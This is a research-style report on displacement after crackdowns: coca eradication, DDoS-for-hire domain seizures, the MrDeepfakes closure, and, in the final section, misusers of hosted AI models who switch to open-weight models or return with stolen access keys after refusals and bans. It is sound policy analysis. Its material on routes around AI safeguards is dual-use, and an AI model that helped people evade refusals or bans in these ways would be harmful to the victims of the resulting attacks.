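### Smuggling routes in Mexico

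The effect of the air campaign is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. Melissa Dell's 2015 study of Mexico avoids much of this problem. The conservative National Action Party was leading a crackdown on trafficking, so Dell compared towns where its candidates for mayor had narrowly won with towns where they had narrowly lost. Chance largely decides a very close election, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Drug-related killings rose substantially after the party's narrow victories, apparently because rival gangs tried to take over from those the crackdown had weakened.

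Dell modelled the road network to find out where the drugs went. She assumed that traffickers take the cheapest route to the United States and that a crackdown makes passing through a town more costly. When the party won a close election, the model predicted which other roads traffickers would use, and drug seizures and violence did increase along those roads.

Her method also doesn't require looking for displacement only within a fixed zone around the treated area, which is useful because the next-best road may run through a town far from the crackdown. But seizures reveal only part of the traffic, so the study is much better evidence that traffickers changed routes than of how much of the trade survived.

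### Tests across the three countries

Raffo López and colleagues used yearly data to test for displacement between Colombia, Peru and Bolivia. They related each country's coca area to the combined area in the other two, controlling for its own area the year before, its eradication and the US price of cocaine. When the combined area in the other two countries fell by 1 per cent, coca area rose by 1.06 per cent in Colombia, 0.84 per cent in Bolivia and 1.33 per cent in Peru. They concluded that eradication in any one country had almost no net effect.

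The percentages do not show that displacement was complete, because the countries grew very different amounts of coca. In 1990, a 1 per cent decrease in Peru and Bolivia would have been 1,716 hectares and a 1.06 per cent increase in Colombia would have been 425, giving a leakage rate of 0.25. By 2000, the same percentages would have meant 580 hectares lost and 1,731 gained, a leakage rate of 3.

The design also cannot establish that eradication was the cause, because it compares each country's coca with its neighbours' coca rather than with its neighbours' eradication. If Colombian traffickers had decided to buy leaf at home to save on transport, Peru's crop would have shrunk, Colombia's would have grown, and the result would have looked the same. Each regression estimated several effects from only 19 years of data.

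### Tests within Colombia

Tests within Colombia can draw on far more data, because the UN uses satellite images to estimate how much coca each municipality has on 31 December. Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits: Forced eradication and coca crops in Colombia*, studied 1,116 municipalities from 2001 to 2015. In simplified notation, they estimated

Y(i,t) = λ × N(i,t) + β × S(i,t−1) + θ × R(i,t−1) + a(i) + g(t) + e(i,t)

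Y is the change in municipality i's coca area during year t, and N is the change in coca area in the bordering municipalities. S is the area that planes sprayed in municipality i the year before, and R is the area they sprayed in the bordering municipalities that year. The last three terms have the same meanings as in the OxyContin equation, with municipalities in place of states. The full model also includes other influences, such as armed conflict and public spending.

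Each extra hectare sprayed in a municipality was followed by 0.09 hectares less new coca there and 0.07 hectares less in neighbouring municipalities. If growers had moved next door, coca in the neighbouring municipalities should have increased. Uprooting bushes by hand had a smaller local effect and no measurable effect on neighbours. An earlier version, *Is there a balloon effect?* (Dávalos and Morales, 2019), covered the years to 2010 and found reductions of 0.08 hectares locally and 0.03 hectares in neighbouring municipalities. The researchers suggest that growers who learn of spraying nearby are deterred because they expect their own fields to be next.

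Most of the estimated effect on neighbours comes from λ. Coca in adjoining municipalities tends to rise and fall together, and the model treats this as one municipality influencing another. A shared cause, such as an armed group moving into the area, would produce the same pattern. Dávalos and Morales therefore also estimated a model that attributes the pattern to unobserved shared causes. The estimated reduction in neighbouring municipalities was still 0.06 hectares.

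However, the model may miss some displacement because it measures new coca only in the year after spraying. If growers lost their fields in March and replanted next door by December, the UN would have counted the new fields in the year of the spraying.

#### Spraying goes where the coca is

Governments spray where there is a lot of coca, so a simple comparison of sprayed and unsprayed areas could make spraying look like a cause of coca. Spraying can also look more effective than it is. If planes arrive at the peak of a local boom, coca may decline the next year even without spraying, and it may also decline in neighbouring municipalities that shared the boom. The neighbours' decline would look like diffusion of benefits. Dávalos and Morales account for municipalities that always have a lot of coca, but not for temporary peaks.

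Reyes looked for differences in spraying that were unrelated to how much coca was grown. Armed groups often shot at the spray planes, and the planes' helicopter escorts could fly only 80 miles from their base. Between 2001 and 2006, planes sprayed an average of 669 hectares in coca-growing municipalities within that range and 176 in those beyond it, although the two sets of municipalities grew similar amounts of coca. Reyes argues that, because the bases were at existing airports, distance from a base should affect coca only through spraying. From this difference, he estimated that 1 per cent more spraying increased coca cultivation by slightly less than 1 per cent.

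Reyes's estimate contradicts Dávalos and Morales even on the local effect of spraying. Growers planting extra to cover expected losses could explain it, but there are reasons to doubt the estimate. Places near airports may also have better roads or more soldiers, either of which could affect coca directly. In the raw averages, places within range of an airport had almost four times as much spraying but only 24 per cent more coca, and the difference in coca could be due to chance. Nationally, spraying more than doubled between 2001 and 2006 while coca fell by 46 per cent. If Reyes's estimate held for the whole country, other influences would have had to cut coca by about three-quarters.

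#### Parks and indigenous reserves

Dávalos and Morales found signs of displacement around protected land. Planes could not spray in natural parks until 2005 or in indigenous reserves until 2007, so growers could use both as refuges. In the 2022 study, coca increased by about 24 hectares in municipalities with reserves and 38 in their neighbours after the rule for reserves changed. One explanation is that growers left the reserves once planes could spray there.

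But the two versions of the study differ on where this happened. The 2019 version found a large increase around natural parks and no clear increase in the neighbours of municipalities with reserves. The later version, with five more years of data, found no effect of parks but did find an effect of reserves, though the increase in neighbouring municipalities was only borderline significant. Because the results changed so much, they are weak evidence of displacement from either parks or reserves.

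### Short and long distances

Spraying could reduce coca growing in neighbouring municipalities (diffusion) and also shift it to other countries (displacement). Colombian municipalities affected by coca average about 1,900 square kilometres, so most neighbours are within tens of kilometres of each other. Their growers may see or hear about the same spray planes and have little reason to think the next municipality is safer. But a trafficker who needs leaf can buy it from farmers hundreds of kilometres away who have never seen a spray plane.

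Comparing neighbouring areas would not reveal a long-distance move in coca growing, even within Colombia. In 2001, the country's coca was concentrated in the Amazon region, but by 2015 it also clustered on the Pacific coast and in the north. *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron 261.000 hectáreas* (Murcia, 2026) reports that the Pacific region's coca area grew from 107,078 hectares in 2023 to 121,612 in 2024. This exceeded the national increase, so coca elsewhere in Colombia must have declined. In Bolivia, too, coca expanded in the Cochabamba lowlands in 2025 and declined in the Yungas valleys, according to *UNODC reporta aumento de cultivos de coca en el Trópico* (Erbol, 2026). These shifts may have nothing to do with eradication, but they show how far coca growing can move.

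The price mechanism is even harder to detect by comparing municipalities. If spraying raises the price of leaf throughout Colombia, growers everywhere have a reason to plant more. The term g(t) removes any change common to the whole country, including any such increase in planting. Comparisons between firms miss carbon leakage through fuel prices for a similar reason.

The displaced planting could also be spread too thinly to notice. Taken at face value, the 2022 estimates mean that spraying 100 hectares prevents 16 hectares of new coca, 9 locally and 7 in neighbouring areas. Growers could cancel that reduction by planting about 330 square metres more in each of Colombia's 485 affected municipalities, or 16 hectares more in Peru.

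Evidence is still limited that eradication reduces planting nearby or pushes it into other countries. Spraying may have led growers to plant less in surrounding areas, but the local booms could have ended without it. Coca growing moved between countries in the 1990s, but nobody has measured how much of that shift eradication caused. A better test would relate eradication in one country to leaf prices and new planting in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru.

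In July 2026, Colombia's incoming president was promising to restart eradication on an industrial scale, which may soon give researchers an opportunity to study displacement. Coca grows in only 180 of the country's 1,122 municipalities, and ten of those have half of it, according to Indepaz's *Boletin de Noticias del ODEI Junio 2026* (2026). If the government concentrates on those ten, researchers will need to look for new coca nearby, but also in the 942 municipalities that now have none and in Peru and Bolivia.

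## Closing online services: DDoS-for-hire sites and MrDeepfakes

Someone whose website the police have seized needs a new web address, which costs a few dollars and can be working the same day, whereas a coca grower who moves to another valley needs new land and new bushes. The website's customers can follow without leaving home. Unfamiliar territory kept many offenders in Jersey City from moving, and transport costs help keep steelworks in Europe, but distance hardly matters online, so one might expect displacement there to be fast and almost complete.

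Customers still have to find the new site and decide whether to trust it. A site that sells something illegal depends on a trusted name, because cheated customers cannot complain to anyone. When the police seize the site's address, that name leads to a police notice. An apparent replacement could be genuine, a fraud or a police trap, and search engines may not list it. Two recent studies measured what happened after such closures, one of sites that sell cyberattacks and the other of a site for sexual images made with AI.

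### Seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS, floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. DDoS-for-hire sites sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, for a few dollars a month or about $20 for unlimited use. Most attacks last 5 to 10 minutes. They are usually too weak to shut down a major website, but they can knock a household offline. Some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online school exam or disconnect an opponent from a game.

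*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies the largest campaign against DDoS-for-hire services up to that time. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 services, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, American authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 services. Nine of those 11 had lost a domain in December and come back.

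Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets by testing and ranking the services every week. In return they got data that people who study displacement rarely have. The researchers hosted the police notice that appeared on seized domains, so they could log who was still looking for a service and which other seized sites the same visitor tried. They also followed 52 of the channels on Telegram, a messaging app, where the services announced their new addresses.

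The researchers measured the attacks themselves using two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the running totals that most of the services publish to attract customers.

#### How many sites and customers came back

Of the 48 services that lost domains in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept their old name and changed only the ending of the address. The other 23 never reopened. Two openly gave up, and the rest went quiet. All 11 services hit in May came back, half of them within 42 hours. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours in December to two in May.

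Few customers followed the services that returned. The domains seized in December had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later their replacements drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90 per cent, slightly more than these round numbers imply. They compared the replacements with all the seized domains, so part of the loss comes from services that never reopened.

The visitor logs suggest that many people did not know where else to go. Three-quarters of the roughly 653,000 internet addresses that connected to the seized domains connected to only one of them, though an internet address does not always correspond to one person. A popular directory of DDoS-for-hire services shut down after the December seizures, and search results filled up with news stories and legal warnings. Customers who did not follow a service's Telegram channel could easily miss its new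 web address, and those who found it often had to register again.

Britain's National Crime Agency also tried to make customers suspicious. Before the December seizures, it set up fake DDoS-for-hire sites that let people register and then showed them a warning. The sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but the agency revealed them publicly in March 2023, which gave customers a reason to distrust any site they did not know. On HackForums, a large hacking forum, people warned each other about the fake sites. Claims that such services were legal, or that the police ignored them, became much less common than five years earlier.

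#### How many attacks the seizures prevented

Attacks fell by much less than visits. To estimate the effect, Vu and colleagues fitted a regression to weekly attack counts from July 2021 to June 2023. In simplified notation,

log A(t) = trend + month + b × W(t) + c × X(t) + d × V(t)

A is the expected number of attacks in week t. W is 1 in the weeks after the December seizures and 0 otherwise. X and V are the equivalent indicators for Christmas 2021 and the May seizures. The December seizures multiplied the number of attacks by e to the power b. In one set of decoy servers, b was −0.499, so the number of attacks was multiplied by 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

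| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled change, with 95% interval | Modelled change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62 to −3) | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63 to −13) | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26 to −4) | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% (−8 to +6) | −20% |
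| The services' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20 to −5) | −9%, not significant |

UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet. DDoS-for-hire services rely heavily on UDP attacks, in which the attacker sends badly configured servers small requests that appear to come from the victim's address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoy servers record only these attacks. A fall in UDP attacks but not in TCP attacks therefore suggests that the seizures affected the services. The services' own totals are more than 100 times larger than any other count and may be inflated, but they fell at the same time.

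Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20–40 per cent and treat it as an upper bound, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. As the last column shows, the model estimates about the same fall at Christmas 2021, when the police seized nothing, in both the Hopscotch data and NETSCOUT's count of UDP attacks. Only the AmpPot data differ clearly between the two years. With just two Christmases in the data, the model cannot confidently separate the effect of the season from that of the seizures.

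The fall, whatever its size, lasted about six weeks at most, and attacks in the Hopscotch data then rose above their earlier level. A 30 per cent fall lasting six weeks would prevent 3.5 per cent of a year's attacks. The seizures in May had no statistically significant effect in any of the data, but the AmpPot estimate was a fall of 33 per cent, with an interval from −58 to +9 per cent, so a real effect is possible.

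#### Why attacks recovered without the visitors

If most visitors never returned, the attacks must have come from other people, or from the same people using other services. The visitor figures cover the seized domains, their replacements and the police's fake sites, so they would not include a customer who moved to a service that the police had left alone or to one that opened later. Two large services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that services reported, survived both rounds of seizures but did not grow unusually fast. Most of the recovery came from new, small services.

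Website visits are also a poor measure of how many attacks occur. The people who gave up may have been curious teenagers who seldom bought anything, while the heaviest customers may have found a new supplier. Some customers are resellers whose software orders attacks automatically, without visiting the website. Vu and colleagues found that one customer's software was still sending hundreds of requests a day to a seized service months after it had closed.

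Earlier closures had lasted longer. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 domains and arrested three operators in December 2018. Two of the three largest services closed, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of a smaller market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name. From then on, the services' own attack totals rose faster than UDP attacks did. The researchers think this was because customers were switching to attacks from botnets (networks of hijacked devices), and that part of the recovery was therefore displacement to another method.

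The longest effect came after October 2016, when HackForums closed the section where DDoS-for-hire services advertised. Attacks fell by about 30 per cent for 13 weeks. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in 2018, and its successors never became popular. Police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known services in the weeks before the HackForums closure, so the closure may not have caused the whole drop.

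Payment was another obstacle. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, one of those two services, which found that only 11 per cent of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after they could no longer use PayPal. Some of the others may have gone to a competitor, and vDOS probably stayed profitable. But it evidently lost many customers over a small inconvenience, even though anyone with a computer could have used Bitcoin instead.

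Closures can also provoke new harm. After Dutch police led the operation that shut down Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 per cent worldwide but rose by 146 per cent in the Netherlands for four weeks, apparently in revenge. The additional Dutch attacks were new rather than displaced, and an evaluator who counted only attacks outside the Netherlands would have overstated the benefit.

### Adverts aimed at customers

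After a DDoS-for-hire site is seized, its customers still want attacks. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency tried to reduce that demand by buying Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for such services and warned them that the attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index set to 100 for each country in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the adverts ran, so attacks on Britain stopped growing. The American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8 over the same periods. The adverts appeared only in Britain, and the researchers argue that attackers and victims tend to live in the same country, since many attacks are between players of online games.

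The comparison is between only two countries, and the adverts were not the only possible reason for fewer attacks in Britain. On 19 December 2017, just before the campaign began, a British court sentenced a teenager for his part in vDOS, and Collier and colleagues estimate that British attacks were 20 per cent lower for the next three weeks. The sentencing could explain a dip in January but is unlikely to explain six months without growth. British attacks rose sharply in August, after the campaign had ended, which also suggests that the adverts had been holding them down. Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

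If the adverts worked, displacement should have been low, because a teenager who decides against an attack after learning that it is a crime has no reason to look for another supplier. However, the people most likely to respond had probably never bought an attack before, and a warning is unlikely to deter someone who already knows the law.

#### Enforcement in 2026

Police now combine the two approaches. In April 2026, authorities from 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent warnings to more than 75,000 users identified from seized databases, according to CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown*. They also had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results and bought adverts aimed at young people. U.S. authorities took down eight domains, including those of two services that advertised tens of thousands of attacks a day,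 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*. Europol, the EU's police agency, calls this a "prevention phase", which includes warnings posted on the blockchains that customers use for payment, The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports.

These numbers measure police activity and don't show how many attacks were prevented. A determined operator can last for years despite a seizure. American authorities seized a domain connected to NightmareStresser in 2022 and had to seize the service again in September 2026. By then it had more than 550,000 users, according to security experts cited by Greig (2026) in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

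### MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2018 Reddit, a network of discussion forums, banned a forum devoted to deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos made with AI. The ban cleared the material from Reddit, but a week later a site called MrDeepfakes opened solely to host it. The site became one of the largest places to share sexual deepfakes of real people, nearly all of them women, without their consent.

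MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025, posting a message that an essential service provider had withdrawn for good. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The president had already said he would sign it. The timing suggests that the Act was the reason for the shutdown, but nobody has confirmed it.

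Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effect of these two events on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous forum, where they counted posts on a board for sexual requests. They read 1,000 posts that had started discussions there, and 86 per cent asked for a fake sexual image of someone, usually a private person such as a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. The other two were large pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a section for deepfakes and other fakes. On Website B they studied three categories, "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

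#### The synthetic control method

A rise in posts after April 2025 would mean little if the whole site was growing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built a comparison for each series out of the other pornographic sections of the same site, which the law should not have affected. No single section behaves just like the deepfake section, but a weighted average of several may. A computer chooses the weights so that the average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. This average is the synthetic control, and its path after the event is the estimate of what would otherwise have happened:

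gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁ × X₁(t) + w₂ × X₂(t) + …]

Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, the X terms are the numbers of posts in the other sections that week, and the weights w are fixed, never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the average of two other sections, each with a weight of one half, matched the deepfake section until April. If that average is 1,000 posts in a later week and the deepfake section has 1,700, the gap is 700 posts.

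To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers ran a placebo test. They pretended that each of the other sections was the one affected, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the size of its gaps before and after April. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank by size of change, divided by the number of sections compared. If it changes the most out of 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

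| Series | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active "AI-generated" contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
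| 4chan, request posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The gaps are averages over the 23 weeks after the House vote. A gap of 737 is very large for Website A, where the section had about 1,600 posts a week over the whole study period. The 4chan result cannot reach the usual 5 per cent threshold because the lowest possible p-value with ten boards to compare is 0.100. Two of the three categories on Website B showed no significant change. The researchers dropped the contributor counts for those two because no combination of other sections matched them well beforehand.

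#### Did the activity come from MrDeepfakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Their data are fairly good evidence that activity on these three sites did not collapse when the law passed. The evidence that the extra posts came from MrDeepfakes is much weaker, because the study did not track individual users between sites.

First, displacement from MrDeepfakes can hardly account for increases this large. The site had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over its lifetime, or about 134 posts a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. Website A also gained around 2,600 more newly active contributors than expected in 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last year, some of its silent visitors may have begun posting elsewhere, and a contributor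 who stops for two months counts as new again, but these factors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

The timing also makes the closure of MrDeepfakes in May a less likely cause. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, but a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act may also have had an effect. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to that date, the average gap was much the same, at 763 posts a week, which confirms that something changed on Website A.

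An unrelated incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the event came three days after the site returned. Boards may have recovered at different speeds for reasons unconnected with the law. On Website B, "AI-generated" posts dipped slightly at first and rose sharply only from mid-June. That category can include images of people who do not exist, and users choose the labels themselves. If some users switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" to avoid attention, the first category would shrink and the second would grow without any change in what people posted.

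The results at all three sites could also be explained by software for making such images becoming better and easier to use. That would increase deepfakes but not the ordinary pornography in the synthetic control, so the gap would widen even if no law had passed and no site had closed. The placebo test shows that the AI sections changed more than the others, but not why, so it does not rule this out.

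It is also impossible to calculate a leakage rate from these results, because that would require the number of posts that the closure prevented on MrDeepfakes, and the study has no weekly figures for that site. The study also covers only three of the places where displaced users could have gone. Total activity may have risen, as the researchers believe, or the law may have slowed growth that would otherwise have been faster.

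### Other closures and the seizures of June 2026

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies of bans on other online communities. Some found that bans reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed them, while others found that members regrouped elsewhere, often on less visible sites with weaker moderation. These findings are compatible, because a ban can reduce abuse on one platform while part of the community continues on another. Vu and colleagues mention a harassment forum that recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to force it offline in 2022.

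Sex advertising is a closer parallel to MrDeepfakes, since a law and a closure again happened at about the same time. In 2018 two large American advertising sites closed within two weeks of Congress passing bills against online sex trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith, as summarised by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that advertisements and visitors at offshore sites increased significantly within months. They found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or on violence against women.

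Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose data end in September 2025, saw no sign that the three sites were removing deepfakes. Enforcement has become more visible since. In June 2026, American authorities seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first domains they had taken under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested a man in Nice as part of the same investigation. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that the police counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on CFake, depicting 14,000 people, and four million views a month. In September, a court imposed the first sentence under the Act, 15 years in prison, though Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) notes that the man's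 crimes also included threats of violence.

An arrest may do more than a seizure, because an operator in custody cannot quickly register a new domain. But CFake's 200,000 account holders can still look for another site, and Malwarebytes points out that the AI models used to make the images are still available.

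## Safeguards on hosted AI models when open-weight models are available

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable AI models on computers they control, and customers use them through a website or an app. The developer of a hosted model like this can refuse a request, watch for misuse and ban an account. Other developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Once people have copies of such an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back.

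Safeguards on hosted models may send some people to open-weight ones. Nobody seems to have measured how many, but AI developers publish reports on the people they ban, and researchers have tested how useful open-weight models would be to someone who switched.

### What a blocked user can do next

| Next step | What an evaluator needs to know | Who might know it |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | How many do, and for how long | Hardly anyone, except through interviews or seized devices |
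| Return to the same service | How many get back in, and how soon the developer bans them again | The developer, if it recognises them |
| Use another hosted model | How capable it is, and how strict its safeguards are | Developers who compare their records |
| Use an open-weight model | How capable it is, and whether the person can afford to run it | Investigators, after an attack |
| Work without AI | How much difference the AI would have made | Investigators, by comparing similar attacks |

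If p is the share of blocked attempts that end in each of these ways, and h is the relative harm of each, the share of the safeguard's benefit that survives is

1 − (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …)

h is measured relative to the same attempt made with the hosted model's help, so it is 0 for people who give up. Spies and professional scammers still have a reason to continue after a refusal, as a thief does after a patrol drives him off, but a teenager who asked for a computer virus out of curiosity may lose interest.

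In a hypothetical example, a company blocks 100 people from misusing its hosted model. Forty give up, and 60 switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them. If those 60 do half as much harm as a result, the safeguard still prevents 70 per cent of the harm (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). If the open-weight model later becomes as useful as the hosted one, the safeguard prevents 40 per cent.

The result also depends on who switches. Suppose the 60 who switch are the most determined, and would have done 90 per cent of the harm. Then 55 per cent of the benefit remains while the substitute is half as useful, but only 10 per cent remains once the substitute catches up. Counting the people who gave up would not show this. When police seized DDoS-for-hire sites, most visitors disappeared, but attacks recovered within about six weeks.

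Relative harm can exceed 1, because nobody monitors what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Suppose a company could let the 100 attempts begin and stop a fifth of them before they did any damage. An attempt on its service would do 80 per cent as much harm, on average, as the same attempt on an equally capable open-weight model, so h is 1.25. If 60 people switch after a refusal, refusing has only 25 per cent of the benefit it would have if nobody switched. If more than 80 switch, the company would prevent more harm by monitoring the attempts than by refusing them.

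### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused. The user went ahead anyway, and about two weeks later asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

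OpenAI's investigators found posts on several websites that matched the progress report and had apparently been made without the company's models. Few people saw them. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

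The attempt was displaced, but nobody can say whether the campaign did more or less harm than it would have with ChatGPT's advice. Another case suggests that AI makes little difference to such campaigns. A Russian-linked operation used ChatGPT to write a batch of posts from a single prompt and published six of them from different accounts on X. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, probably because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. If followers matter that much, refusing to help with a campaign can't prevent much harm, even when the user has no other model to use.

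OpenAI only learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user came back for help with something else. If the user had stopped making requests, OpenAI could not have told from the account's activity whether they had given up or moved entirely to another model.

The same user's reports described hundreds of staff and the systematic use of AI models run on the operators' own computers. According to one report, teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, though OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI's earlier reports, including one from October 2025, had described users in China who sought to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different models at different stages of their work.

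Using several models is not necessarily displacement. A police unit may prefer to run a model on its own computers for secrecy or to save money, in which case it would have done so even if ChatGPT had refused none of its requests.

### What Anthropic's banned accounts show

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

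Hackers may have become more dangerous, but the figures could have other explanations. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their score also includes how much the model helped, so it could have risen because Claude, Anthropic's model, had improved, even if the same people were making the same requests. Displacement could also have raised the score, because if people with simple needs had moved to free open-weight models, those who stayed would have been riskier on average. The 832 accounts also include only those whose activity Anthropic had enough detail to classify.

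The analysis is more useful for showing what people wanted from the model. Guru and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the accounts sought help with developing tools such as malware. Only 6.5 per cent used Claude to move from computer to computer inside a network they had broken into, and these accounts had the highest risk scores. An open-weight model may be good enough for writing a simple malicious program but much worse than a hosted model at running a long attack inside a network. If so, safeguards on the best hosted models would displace many minor offenders to open-weight models but prevent more of the harm that the most dangerous offenders could do.

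#### Little known misuse of the strongest models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, fraud and attempts to misuse biology. All but one involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the company's less capable models. In the other case, someone used a stronger model for illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The company found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most capable models.

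Successful deterrence could explain this pattern, and Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce its strongest models' ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. Displacement could also explain it, since someone Fable refused could have turned to Opus, another company's model or an open-weight one. A simpler explanation for Mythos is that most criminals never had access to it, because Anthropic announced it only in April 2026 and initially let only selected organisations use it. The company may also have missed some misuse, particularly by people skilled enough to hide it.

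Chance could also play a part, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new. If a model handled a tenth of the company's traffic and people misused all its models at the same rate, a set of 20 cases would include none from that model about 12 per cent of the time.

Anthropic could test some of these explanations with its own data. Its records should show whether people repeated a request to Opus after Fable refused it, but not whether they moved to a competitor or a downloaded model, because each developer can see only its own users. The study of deepfake sites also could not show whether people moved from one service to another. The researchers who hosted the police notice on seized DDoS-for-hire sites could see such moves, at least among those sites.

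Some people also return under another customer's name. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a company, stole access keys for AI services, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such misuse looks like a legitimate customer's activity until someone notices it, so a developer's count of returning users will probably be too low.

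### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Researchers usually express the difference in capability between open-weight and hosted models as a lag, the time since the best hosted models were at the level an open-weight model has now reached. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the lag on an index that combines many tests of general ability. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favours open models, uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, compare models on hacking tasks. The most recent figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026.

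| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | The best available | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

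The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. But AISI measured a 6-to-10-month lag in hacking ability through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two hosted models, released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

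#### From a lag to relative harm

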